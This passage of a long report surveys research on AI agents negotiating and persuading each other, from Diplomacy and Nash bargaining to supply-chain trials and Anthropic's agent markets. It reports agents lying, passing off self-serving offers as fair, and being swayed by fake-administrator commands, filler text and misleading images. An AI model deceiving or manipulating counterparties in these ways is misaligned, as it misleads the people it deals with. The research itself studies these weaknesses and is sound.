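| Punishment by the partner | The partner must recognise the breaker while they still deal with each other | Both parties need the same version of the promise | The partner must be able to see what the other side did |
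| Reputation | Strangers must recognise the breaker later, even under a new name | Strangers must be able to read the record and trust it | Strangers must be able to reach the same verdict |
| Binding contract | The sender must have authority to commit its organisation | Whoever enforces the contract must hold the record | The enforcer must be able to apply the test, perhaps automatically |

Kramár and colleagues tested only punishment by the betrayed partner. Their agents didn't warn others about a cheat, so the cheat could betray one player and still sign contracts with the next. Warnings would let others share the burden of punishment, but South could then falsely accuse North of breaking a promise. A signed copy of the promise would help other firms judge the accusation.

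When a contract is written as a set of permitted moves, any move outside the set is a breach. Promises in commitment-based languages can also be checked, as long as the promised result is visible. People can disagree about what a prose promise such as "I'll back you up in the north" covers, which is why Duffy and colleagues needed a second model to judge. Explicit markers for the final terms, like those in *GenCoord*, would leave less room for disagreement.

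Software can sometimes make it impossible to break a deal. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a Diplomacy framework in which an agent that has accepted a deal has to carry out the orders it agreed to. The software can enforce the deal because every order passes through it. It could not enforce a deal about sending lorries in the same way unless it also controlled the depot gate.

The dispute over Cicero also shows why a language needs a way to withdraw a promise, as FIPA's `refuse` allows. Plans sometimes change for good reasons. *we need to talk about cicero* compares two people who get a job in another town after agreeing to share a flat, one who tells the prospective flatmate at once and one who says nothing for weeks. If Cicero had told England before the orders were due that its offer no longer stood, she could have defended herself. Two firms could agree on a deadline for withdrawals,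 after which any departure from the promise counts as a breach.

A single agent ran each country in these experiments, so none of the experiments tested an AI organisation. However, Cicero's two components resemble a company whose sales staff accurately describe the current plan but can't make the operations staff follow it.

### Reasons, checks and the players left out

Cicero had a limited ability to persuade with reasons. In a test game against one of its designers, who was playing Turkey, Cicero was trying to take Tunis and suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey objected that they were impossible targets. Cicero replied with the moves that would capture Rome, which Turkey could check against the board, and Turkey agreed. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over whether Cicero asked questions or explained its actions, and the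 agents that Kramár and colleagues built exchanged no reasons.

Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over with a particular method of persuasion. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had little effect, while lies and apologies did better. Lies succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts, and commands from a fake administrator in 31 per cent. The targets were all copies of Mistral Small, a small model that had no instructions to resist, so stronger agents might respond differently.

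Players can check promises about moves as soon as everyone reveals their orders, but by then a broken promise may already have hurt them. They also have no way to see what their partners are telling other players. England couldn't read the messages between Cicero and Germany, and *Should I Trust You?* notes that players who plan together against others have to do so in secret.

The players left out of a deal are often its target. Only one country can win outright, so a deal that improves two agents' positions usually worsens someone else's. The agents in the DeepMind experiment considered only the two signatories' prospects when they chose a contract. Punishing agents that break deals therefore also makes deals against a third country more dependable. Residents near the depot would have the same problem with a contract for 30 night runs, because they would sleep better if one of the firms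 broke it.

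## Bargaining by AI agents in supply chains and test markets

Some companies already let software bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Courts can enforce a supply contract but not an alliance in the game Diplomacy, so the main uncertainty in supply chains is which terms the agents will accept and who benefits from them.

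### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out which deal two rational bargainers should reach if both know what every option is worth to each of them. They should pick the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the no-agreement outcome. North and South each earn 40 without a deal. If *u*ₙ and *u*ₛ are their earnings under a schedule, they should choose the schedule with the highest value of

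(*u*ₙ − 40) × (*u*ₛ − 40)

| Schedule | North's gain | South's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 night runs | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 night runs | 12 | 9 | 108 |
| 30 night runs | 20 | 6 | 120 |

The answer is 30 night runs, although South gains less from that schedule than from either alternative. The product of the two firms' gains is zero if either firm gains nothing, so very one-sided deals score poorly, but the rule doesn't require equal gains.

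Nash derived the rule from four requirements. The firms shouldn't pass up a deal that would make one of them better off and neither worse off. Two bargainers in identical positions should get the same. Removing an option they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result, nor should changing the units each side uses to measure its gains. If North counted its earnings in pence instead of pounds, every product would be 100 times larger, and 30 runs would still give the largest one.

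Nash also assumed that bargainers can mix their options. If North and South could alternate between schedules, they would raise the product slightly, to 121.5, with 30 runs in three weeks out of four and 10 in the fourth. If they could pay each other, they would choose 30 runs every week, because that earns them the most in total, and split the joint gain of 26 equally. North would pay South 7 a week, leaving each with 53.

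The result is sensitive to the no-agreement outcomes. Suppose another depot offers South a deal worth 44 a week. South's gains shrink to 6, 5 and 2, the products become 36, 60 and 40, and the solution without payments is now 10 runs. An offer worth just over 41.5 would be enough to cause this change. South prefers 10 runs to 30, so it has a reason to claim to have such an offer even if it doesn't.

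### Claims that cost nothing

South's claim about the other depot is cheap talk, which is a message that the sender can send without giving anything up and that the receiver can't verify. If the claim always gets South a better schedule, South will make it whether or not it is true, so North learns nothing from it. Similarly, if North pays South more whenever South says its costs are high, South will always say so.

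Cheap talk can still carry some information when the parties' interests partly align, and in 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much. Suppose North reserves loading time for South's lorry. Only South knows how long the lorry needs, and anything from 0 to 60 minutes is equally likely. North wants to reserve exactly the time needed, while South wants an extra 6 minutes to be safe, and for both firms reserving too much is as bad as reserving too little. South can't credibly give an exact figure, because if North believed it, South would add 6 minutes.

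But South can credibly say "short" if the lorry needs less than 18 minutes and "long" if it needs more. North then reserves 9 minutes or 39, the average of each range. For a lorry that needs exactly 18 minutes, South would ideally get 24, which is halfway between 9 and 39, so it gains nothing by moving the boundary. South can't credibly use more than two words here. If it wanted 15 extra minutes or more, it couldn't credibly say anything. Being credible is even harder when haggling over a price, because the seller always wants more and the buyer always wants to pay less.

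If South can forward a signed offer from the other depot, however, North can check the signature and the price. If South sends nothing, North can infer that South probably has no good offer, since a firm that had one would normally want to show it. That inference holds only if North knows that a real offer would exist in writing and that South would be free to share it. A language for bargaining therefore needs a way to attach evidence to a claim and to say who can check it.

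### Why worthwhile deals fail

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can make some lost deals unavoidable. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves and can't be sure beforehand that a trade would benefit both. If both are free to walk away, both act in their own interest, and nobody else puts in money, no bargaining rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

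The seller gains by overstating its cost, and the buyer by understating what it would pay. Rules that remove both temptations have to reward each side for honesty, and the trade doesn't produce enough money for both rewards. In a standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Even under the best rules, the two trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so they lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

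More capable agents can't escape this result, because it already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys markets from floor trading to AI agents and concludes that such impossibility results persist while their cost changes. The theorem would apply to North and South if either firm might be better off without a deal, but it doesn't apply as long as both know that every schedule is better than no deal.

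### A supplier and a retailer

Liang and Xu compared language models with bargaining theory in 9,840 negotiations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and in most cases a model negotiated with a copy of itself. A seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for 60. They had to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Only the buyer knew whether demand *D* would average 80 units or 40, and the seller considered the two equally likely. Their profits were:

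- Buyer: 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*
- Seller: *T* − 30*q*

Here E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer expects to sell, since sales can't exceed either the demand or the order. The agents could send free text with their offers, and both got nothing if they didn't agree within ten rounds. They knew the formulas, so they knew that some profitable contract existed.

A buyer that expects high demand has a reason to claim that it expects low demand, because the seller might then accept less money. But to pass as a low-demand buyer, it would have to order about 40 units instead of 80, which would reduce the two firms' combined profit from about 2,160 to about 1,200. A small order is therefore better evidence of low demand than a message saying so. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so most of them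 revealed their level of demand through the quantity they requested.

Liang and Xu also repeated the main experiment, allowing only numerical offers and decisions to accept or reject them. The table compares the results of both versions with their theoretical benchmark for perfectly rational bargainers.

| Result | Free text and offers | Numerical offers only | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
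| Share of the maximum joint profit | 95.4% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 | 1.25 |

The agents took more than twice as long as the benchmark. When each round of delay reduced the value of a deal, they captured 66.2 per cent of the maximum profit, compared with 96.4 per cent for the benchmark. That loss depends on the discount rates Liang and Xu wrote into the prompts, which cut a firm's profit by between 10 and 60 per cent per round. AI agents exchange messages in seconds, so delay would usually cost firms very little unless a person had to approve each offer. Liang and Xu call the discounted figure a stress test, and it shouldn't count as an estimate of what firms would lose.

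Bad contracts are a more practical concern. Agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in negotiations between the least capable models, 19.2 per cent of agreements were bad for at least one party. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group of models and zero for the most capable group. Most of the bad contracts came from two older models that don't work through problems step by step before answering. Firms can guard against such mistakes cheaply by having ordinary software recalculate the profit before a contract takes effect.

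Liang and Xu found that agents divided the profit more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, theory gave the buyer about 13 per cent, but the AI buyers got 40.2 per cent. Patience was still the strongest of the influences they measured. They attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split to it, but that is only about 14 per cent of all the variation, because most of the differences between deals remained unexplained.

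Each agent's prompt stated both sides' patience as a fact, but a real firm could write any number into its agent's prompt. When waiting was moderately costly for the seller, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompts overstated the seller's patience. This gain depends on the buyer believing the number, and a real buyer's agent would have little reason to, since an impatient seller could also say it can wait.

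### Whether wording matters

Agents that could exchange only numbers still agreed 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent when they could use text, so most of these deals didn't depend on verbal persuasion. Text also changed how the agents split the profit for four of the nine models. For example, buyers running on GPT-5-mini got 41.9 per cent of the profit with text and 51.3 per cent without it.

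Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a much more open competition, in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, warmth in the agents' language influenced the outcome.

The two findings are compatible. The supply-chain agents already knew the formulas for both sides' profits and could learn most of the rest from numerical offers. In an open-ended negotiation, agents have to discover what the other side wants, as with the union that cared more about shorter hours than about its pension, and they may learn more from a partner they treat well. Also, Liang and Xu compared text with no text, whereas the competition compared different ways of writing. Text can be unnecessary for most simple deals even if some styles work better than others when agents use it.

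Neither result shows that the agents persuaded each other rationally. A friendly tone gives the other side no reason to pay more, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Liang and Xu used a language model to check whether agents' messages matched their reasoning, and it flagged cases where an agent appealed to fairness while privately pursuing its own profit. Such an appeal can still be a good argument, but the other agent has to judge it by the terms on offer.

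### How much agents should know about each other

If private information causes lost deals, agents might do better by revealing everything. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten recent models, mostly pairing each with copies of itself. They varied how much true information each agent received about its partner. With the least information, an agent knew only its own values or costs. With coarse information, it also learned something general about its partner, such as which goods the partner preferred. With full information, it learned its partner's exact figures.

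Full information reduced the agents' gains most in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submitted one price and could not revise it. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price. The table shows the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved.

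| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With full information, sellers on all ten models asked for higher markups, and buyers on nine of the ten offered less. For example, a seller with a cost of 20 might see that a buyer values the item at 80 and ask for 70, while the buyer, seeing the seller's cost, offers 30. They don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them a total of 60.

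Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that private information can prevent good trades, yet these agents missed more good trades when nothing was private. The two results don't conflict, because agents who see exact figures can tell not only that a trade is worthwhile but also how much they could demand, and in this auction nobody could back down after demanding too much.

The results were more mixed when two agents could talk. In one setting they haggled over the price *p* of a single item that was worth *v* to the buyer and cost the seller *c*. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal with a version of Nash's product:

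4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

An equal split scores 1, and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0. When agents on Grok 4.7 could exchange six messages, full information raised their rate of agreement from 80 to 100 per cent, but the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly equivalent to a 96–4 split. The agent that made the first offer usually got most of the gain. With the same information, agents on Claude Opus 5.5 reached much fairer deals, scoring 0.92 with six messages but 0.24 with two. Two messages allow one offer and one reply, so the second agent can only accept the offer or get nothing.

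In a third setting, agents swapped goods. With two kinds of goods, knowing the order of the partner's preferences was often enough to find a good swap. Exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With ten kinds of goods, there were many more possible swaps, and exact values helped nine of the ten models. Erdogan and colleagues caution that their error estimates cover differences between markets, but not how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again.

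North and South could avoid both extremes by giving their accounts to a mediator. In the experiment, a mediator that had both sides' exact values and tried to maximise the total gain produced nearly optimal swaps, though each swap still needed both agents' consent. The two firms would need a language that lets an agent give a figure to the mediator alone and only a ranking of the schedules to its rival. The mediator would also have to check the accounts, because South has the same motive to exaggerate to a mediator as to North.

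### Stronger agents and people who don't notice

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let Claude agents trade their belongings for them, in a trial the company described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, and at what price. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

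Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. To test whether a stronger model would get better results, Anthropic ran three more markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. People with Opus made about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in these markets was $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

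Anthropic reports that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Their overall rankings are weaker evidence. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to show that they couldn't tell the difference. They had also seen their results from all four markets, whereas real customers couldn't make that comparison and would have less information to judge by.

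A company would probably watch its prices more closely than someone selling an old bike, but it could still overlook a small loss on each of thousands of contracts. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on the agents' quality, but buyers can only choose on quality if they can observe it. A company could check how well its agent bargains by rerunning a sample of its negotiations with different models, as Anthropic did with its markets.

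Tests would need to use the particular models that will face each other, because the more capable model doesn't always win. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models out-bargained the weaker one, whether buying or selling. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, kept only 27.3 per cent of the profit as a seller against top models from other companies.

Giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee an even split either. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91.4 per cent of the profit. If North and South both used that model, the outcome could depend mostly on which firm was the buyer.

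### Agents that misread their principals

An agent can bargain well and still get something its principal doesn't want. In Project Deal, one participant's agent judged his taste correctly but got him the same model of snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of error more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Agents then traded the books for them. Each participant also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood their tastes. The agent ranked a pair of books in the same order as the participant 61 per cent of the time.

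Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but the agents got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books right, and guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and that the agents traded well on what they did know.

The model also affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Prompts did matter in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. The difference may be that entrants there wrote prompts specifically for negotiating, whereas Project Deal's participants mentioned a preferred style during a short interview. Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect because its sample was small.

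Firms can tell their agents much more than a reader can in five minutes, but some things an owner cares about may never appear in the accounts. Suppose South's owners dislike night work so much that 30 runs is worth 43 to them, not the 46 in the accounts. The Nash products become 60, 108 and 60, which makes 10 runs the solution. An agent that knew only the accounts would agree to 30 runs and leave its owners 6 a week worse off by their own standards. It might also defend the schedule with accurate figures and sound arguments, so nothing in the transcript would reveal the mistake.

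Asking the owners to rank a few possible deals before the talks begin would catch some of these errors. The agent could also check with them when its choice depends on something they never mentioned. That would add delay, but much less than asking them to approve every offer.

### Applying the four tests

Agents gave reasons in most of these trials, and other agents sometimes challenged those reasons. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal. In another negotiation, a Gemini agent rejected GPT-5.1's claim that no trade could benefit them both, and found one that achieved the maximum total gain. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often agents left misleading claims unchallenged.

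The agents could check very little for themselves. In the supply-chain and disclosure trials, the researchers provided the shared facts and guaranteed that they were true. The agents in Project Deal had no such help. One falsely said that it had replied slowly because it was moving into a new home. That lie was harmless, but another agent would have been just as unable to detect a lie about the condition of a bike.

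The organisers' rules made the deals binding. In the supply-chain trial, a contract took effect as soon as an agent accepted it, and Anthropic's employees had committed to exchanging whatever their agents agreed on. Neither trial tested whether a firm would honour a contract it regretted, or settled what should happen when an agent accepts a money-losing contract because of an arithmetic error. Two firms could guard against such errors by making an agent's acceptance provisional until each firm's software or staff confirms it, with a short deadline so that neither can use the delay to seek better terms.

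Each trial tested agents individually, so none shows how a team of agents would agree internally on what to offer. The trials also counted only the gains of the people or firms that the agents represented. Agents could get a perfect score while fixing prices at their customers' expense, and Nash's product for the depot leaves out the residents' lost sleep.

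## Manipulation and resistance between AI agents

In the supply-chain trials, agents made nearly as many deals without words as with them. Wording may matter more when an agent must decide whether to believe a claim or grant a request. Experiments since 2025 have examined what makes agents give in, and good reasons often had little effect.

### Asking another agent for money

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play a fundraising game in pairs. In each of 1,049 games, one model held an imaginary $100. It had instructions to keep as much as possible but could donate or invest if it judged that reasonable. The other model played a fundraiser and could make up a story about people in need and appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but its instructions ruled out threats, coercion and deception. Each side had up to ten turns, and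 a third model recorded any sum the holder explicitly committed.

Every model played both roles against every other model, which let the researchers separate the influence of the two sides. They modelled the share of the money that changed hands when requester *r* met holder *h* as

*y* = μ + *f* + *R*ᵣ + *H*ₕ + ε

Here μ is the average, *f* is the effect of the type of appeal, *R*ᵣ is how much more requester *r* obtains than the average, *H*ₕ is how much more holder *h* gives than the average, and ε is everything else. Differences between holders accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in *y*, and differences between requesters for 2 per cent. About half of the variance came from neither, because the same two models could get quite different results when they met again.

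Part of the gap comes from a few extreme models. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two models the researchers had trained to persuade gave away a lot. Without these five models, the split was 22 per cent to 4 per cent.

All the holders had the same instructions, yet Grok 4.1 Fast gave away nothing, GPT-5.4 gave 12 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 30 per cent. A small gift fits those instructions, but giving away the whole $100, which happened in 11 per cent of games, is hard to reconcile with them and looks like the kind of weakness that manipulators exploit. The money was imaginary, however, so some models may have been playing along with a charitable story.

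In half the games the fundraiser spoke for one person, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Fundraisers named an individual in 80 per cent of turns when speaking for one person and 44 per cent when speaking for a group. Holders gave 19.8 per cent of their money in the first case and 22.0 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

The study shows that one emotional appeal worked about as well as another, but it hardly tests good reasons, so it can't rule out that arguments matter. Fundraisers described only 0.6 per cent of their moves as explicit logical argument, while more than half were thanks, rapport-building or emotional appeals. Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that the holder may matter less where the requester can supply evidence or make enforceable commitments.

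The models that most often refused the opening request tended to lose the least overall (rank correlation −0.73). Holders went on to give everything in 4 per cent of games when their first gift was $5 or less, and in 95 per cent when it was over $50.

Training could remove this resistance. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, by training it further on 8,000 persuasive dialogues. The assistant was always the persuader in these dialogues, so they contained almost no examples of it refusing anything. As a holder, the model gave away 12 per cent of its money before this training and 84 per cent afterwards. It barely improved as a fundraiser, raising 19.8 per cent of the other side's money, compared with about 18 per cent for the original model, excluding the half of the original model's games that ended in a technical failure. A company that trained its sales agent this way could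 weaken the agent's resistance to persuasion for very little gain. However, the result comes from one model, and the researchers didn't test training dialogues that included refusals.

### Reasoning and meaningless filler

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects persuasion in seven models, three of which could run with reasoning on or off. In the main task, the target had already answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and the persuader argued for a particular wrong answer. Persuasion succeeded if the target switched to that answer.

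Persuaders' success rate was 21 percentage points higher, on average, when they included their reasoning in the message. Switching on the targets' reasoning reduced the success rate by 3.4 points when persuaders kept their own reasoning private, and by 10.4 points when they shared it.

The researchers then replaced the persuader's reasoning with other material. In this test, the persuader was Hunyuan-7B and the target was Qwen2.5-7B.

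| What accompanied the argument | Targets that switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Blank filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Blank filler produced about four-fifths of the gain that real reasoning did. Success rose from 47.0 to 67.8 per cent as the filler grew from 20 to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). South's agent could therefore be more likely to accept North's claim about the queue if North attached 40 pages of blank filler.

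The message's content had some effect on the target, since the message was less persuasive with another model's reasoning than with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The other model may also have expressed doubts about the wrong answer, in which case the target was responding to a good reason.

Both models in the substitution test were small, and the target had to reply with a single letter, so it had no room to work through the argument. Larger models that reason first might not be persuaded by the filler. More fundamentally, the targets always started with the right answer, so every switch was a mistake. A target that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly, so the experiment can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

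Zhao and colleagues also passed arguments through a third model. One persuader misled its target 54.2 per cent of the time when it wrote directly, but only 19.6 per cent through the intermediary. On questions of opinion, another persuader did slightly better with an intermediary (65.5 per cent) than without one (63.9 per cent). A team that summarises incoming messages may filter out some manipulation, but it may also lose sound arguments.

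### One persuader in a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce, a business software company. Agents discussed statements about public policy for ten rounds on a simulated social network. Each network had 18 to 42 agents, with connections copied from real Twitter accounts, and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One agent had instructions to promote the statement, and in half the simulations a second agent argued against it. The remaining agents could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing.

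After each round, the researchers asked these remaining agents how far they agreed with the statement, on a seven-point scale. They didn't simply record the option each agent chose. They took the probability *p*ₖ that the model assigned to each option *k* and calculated a belief score:

*b* = *p*₁ × 0/6 + *p*₂ × 1/6 + … + *p*₇ × 6/6

The score runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If an agent moves from certainty about option 4 to an even split between options 4 and 5, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.58. A single answer might not show this shift.

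With one persuader, 69 to 83 per cent of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, depending on the model and network. In the densest network, only 22 to 52 per cent did. Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agents Meet*, Salesforce's summary for businesses, that a single persuader "shifted entire networks", which overstates the result, especially for the densest network.

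With an opponent added, 57.8 per cent of GPT-4o agents started out neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. The average opinion ended close to the view the model gave when nobody was trying to persuade it. Opponents' messages were also associated with larger shifts per message than supporters' messages. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, Venkit and colleagues conclude that doubt spreads faster than consensus, but they allow that the topics or the wording might explain the difference.

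Agents said they had changed their minds in only 0.18 per cent of their messages. They softened a position in another 12.4 per cent, so Salesforce's "fewer than 0.2%" somewhat understates how often they signalled a shift. Someone who read only the messages would still have missed much of the change in their positions.

### What a belief score can miss

An agent certain that it is neutral and an agent split evenly between the two extremes both score 0.5, though a good argument might affect them very differently. The agents also answered while looking at a feed that could contain the persuader's posts, so it is unclear whether the new view would last once the posts were gone. Each agent's instructions described its current opinion, so a score may partly measure how well the agent plays a role.

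It is also unclear how much of the movement came from the persuader's messages. With two persuaders, agents that saw more posts from one side consistently moved further towards that side in the next round. With one persuader, this relationship was close to zero and its direction varied by model, so something other than the arguments may have moved some of those agents.

A belief score also doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found that persuasion on an irrelevant subject measurably changed how agents carried out later tasks, but how easily an agent's stated position moved did not reliably predict the size of the change. South's owners would learn more by checking which schedules their agent signs after a long conversation than by asking what it thinks.

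### Persuasion by pictures

Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MMPersuade*, used 450 scenarios to test six models that can process images. They presented essentially the same arguments in text alone, in text with a written description of an image, and in text with the image itself. To measure persuasion, they had GPT-4o rate how far the target model's replies agreed with the persuader, and they checked whether the target now gave the persuader's option a higher probability than its original choice.

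In one scenario, the target played a Starbucks customer and the persuader recommended an independent café. With text alone, the target gave Starbucks a probability of 0.997. Adding a description of a picture contrasting the two shops lowered this to 0.897. When the target saw the picture itself, it gave the café a probability of 0.998. Qiu and colleagues found the same order overall, with images the most persuasive and text alone the least.

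According to Salesforce's summary, the gain from images in sales scenarios was about 17 per cent. In attempts to spread false claims, describing a misleading picture in words made the models more cautious, but showing it to them made them easier to persuade. *Seeing is Believing?*, a revised version of the image study, reports that more capable models resisted ordinary persuasion better but were more susceptible to misleading images. Firms therefore can't assume that a stronger model will be safer.

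A picture can be an excellent reason for a decision. A photograph of the actual bike for sale, dents included, tells a buyer more than the seller's description does. But an AI model generated the pictures in this experiment, so a friendly face in a picture of an invented café is no evidence that the coffee is good. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) argues for auditing agents for visual weaknesses before they cause harm, since agents may choose products or shortlist job applicants partly by what they see.

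### Agreement without argument

Agents can also come to agree without anyone arguing for anything. In a 2025 experiment, Ariel Flint Ashery, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues put language-model agents in groups of 24 to 200. The software repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. Matching names earned a reward. If the names differed, both agents received a penalty and saw the other's choice. Each agent had a memory of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a group.

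Quadir reports for City St George's, University of London, that whole groups of agents settled on a common name with each of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. The groups also came to prefer certain names, and the researchers couldn't trace these preferences to individual agents. Small groups of agents committed to a different name could then get everyone else to switch to it.

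It was rational for the agents to copy their partners, because the experiment rewarded matching and no letter was better than another. Freight firms could sensibly decide in the same way whether a "night run" starts at 10 p.m. or midnight. But copying is a poor way to decide whether 30 night runs are quiet enough for the residents, and an outsider may not be able to tell it from conviction. If 40 firms' agents call 30 runs "standard", they may have examined 40 sets of noise readings, or a few stubborn agents may have repeated the word until the others adopted it. Because the experiment rewarded matching, it doesn't show that agents would copy a false claim about noise as readily as a letter.

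An agreement may therefore result from the length of a message, an attractive picture, a tendency to match other agents or a receiver that rarely refuses. To find out whether the reasons produced the agreement, someone has to change them and see whether the answer changes.

### Separating evidence from rhetoric

Suppose South's owners want to know what persuades their agent. They present it with North's claim that night runs shorten the queue, repeat the conversation many times from the same starting point, and record the probability the agent assigns to the claim at the end of each one.

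They first hold the evidence fixed and vary the rhetoric. In one version, North's agent attaches the gate records and states its claim once. In the other, it attaches the same records but adds flattery and filler and repeats the claim. They then hold the rhetoric fixed and vary the evidence. The weak evidence is one week of North's own records, and the strong evidence is twelve weeks of readings from a council-owned counter.

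Probability theory gives a benchmark for how far the agent should move:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose South's agent starts with 50 per cent confidence in the claim, or odds of 1 to 1. Weak evidence with a ratio of 1.5 should raise its confidence to 60 per cent, and strong evidence with a ratio of 9 should raise it to 90 per cent. The table compares three imaginary agents. The effect of evidence is the average rise in confidence from weak to strong evidence, and the effect of rhetoric is the average rise from plain to loaded wording.

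| South's agent | Weak, plain | Weak, loaded | Strong, plain | Strong, loaded | Effect of evidence | Effect of rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0 |
| Follows the wording | 55% | 85% | 60% | 90% | 5 points | 30 points |
| Never moves | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If North had strong evidence and also used loaded wording, the first two agents would both end at 90 per cent. Anyone who saw only that conversation would think both had responded equally well to the records. South needs both halves of the test because the third agent looks just as immune to rhetoric as the first.

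Most of the experiments described here ran only the first half. Sadab and colleagues varied the emotional appeal, Zhao and colleagues the filler, and Qiu and colleagues the form of the message. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) also belongs in the first half, because it uses a picture as fixed evidence and adds persuasive text that contradicts it. The second half would need receivers that start out wrong and arguments that ought to change their minds.

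The line between evidence and rhetoric isn't always clear. An engineer's qualifications are a reason to trust her reading of a noise meter, but a white coat in an advertisement is no reason to trust the advertisement. Even length can be informative if a long message contains details that somebody could check. The testers therefore have to justify their likelihood ratios, and should try several versions of each message so that one odd phrase doesn't decide the result. They should also record what the agent signs, because its stated probability may not match its actions.

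### Defences and their costs

South's owners could tell their agent to demand evidence. When Zhao and colleagues instructed models to assess a message's logic and evidence and to look for unsupported claims, several models switched to wrong answers less often. But the researchers warn that the instruction can also suppress useful changes of mind, and that a persuader might adapt to it. Demanding evidence also takes time, may require North to reveal business records, and helps only if South can check them.

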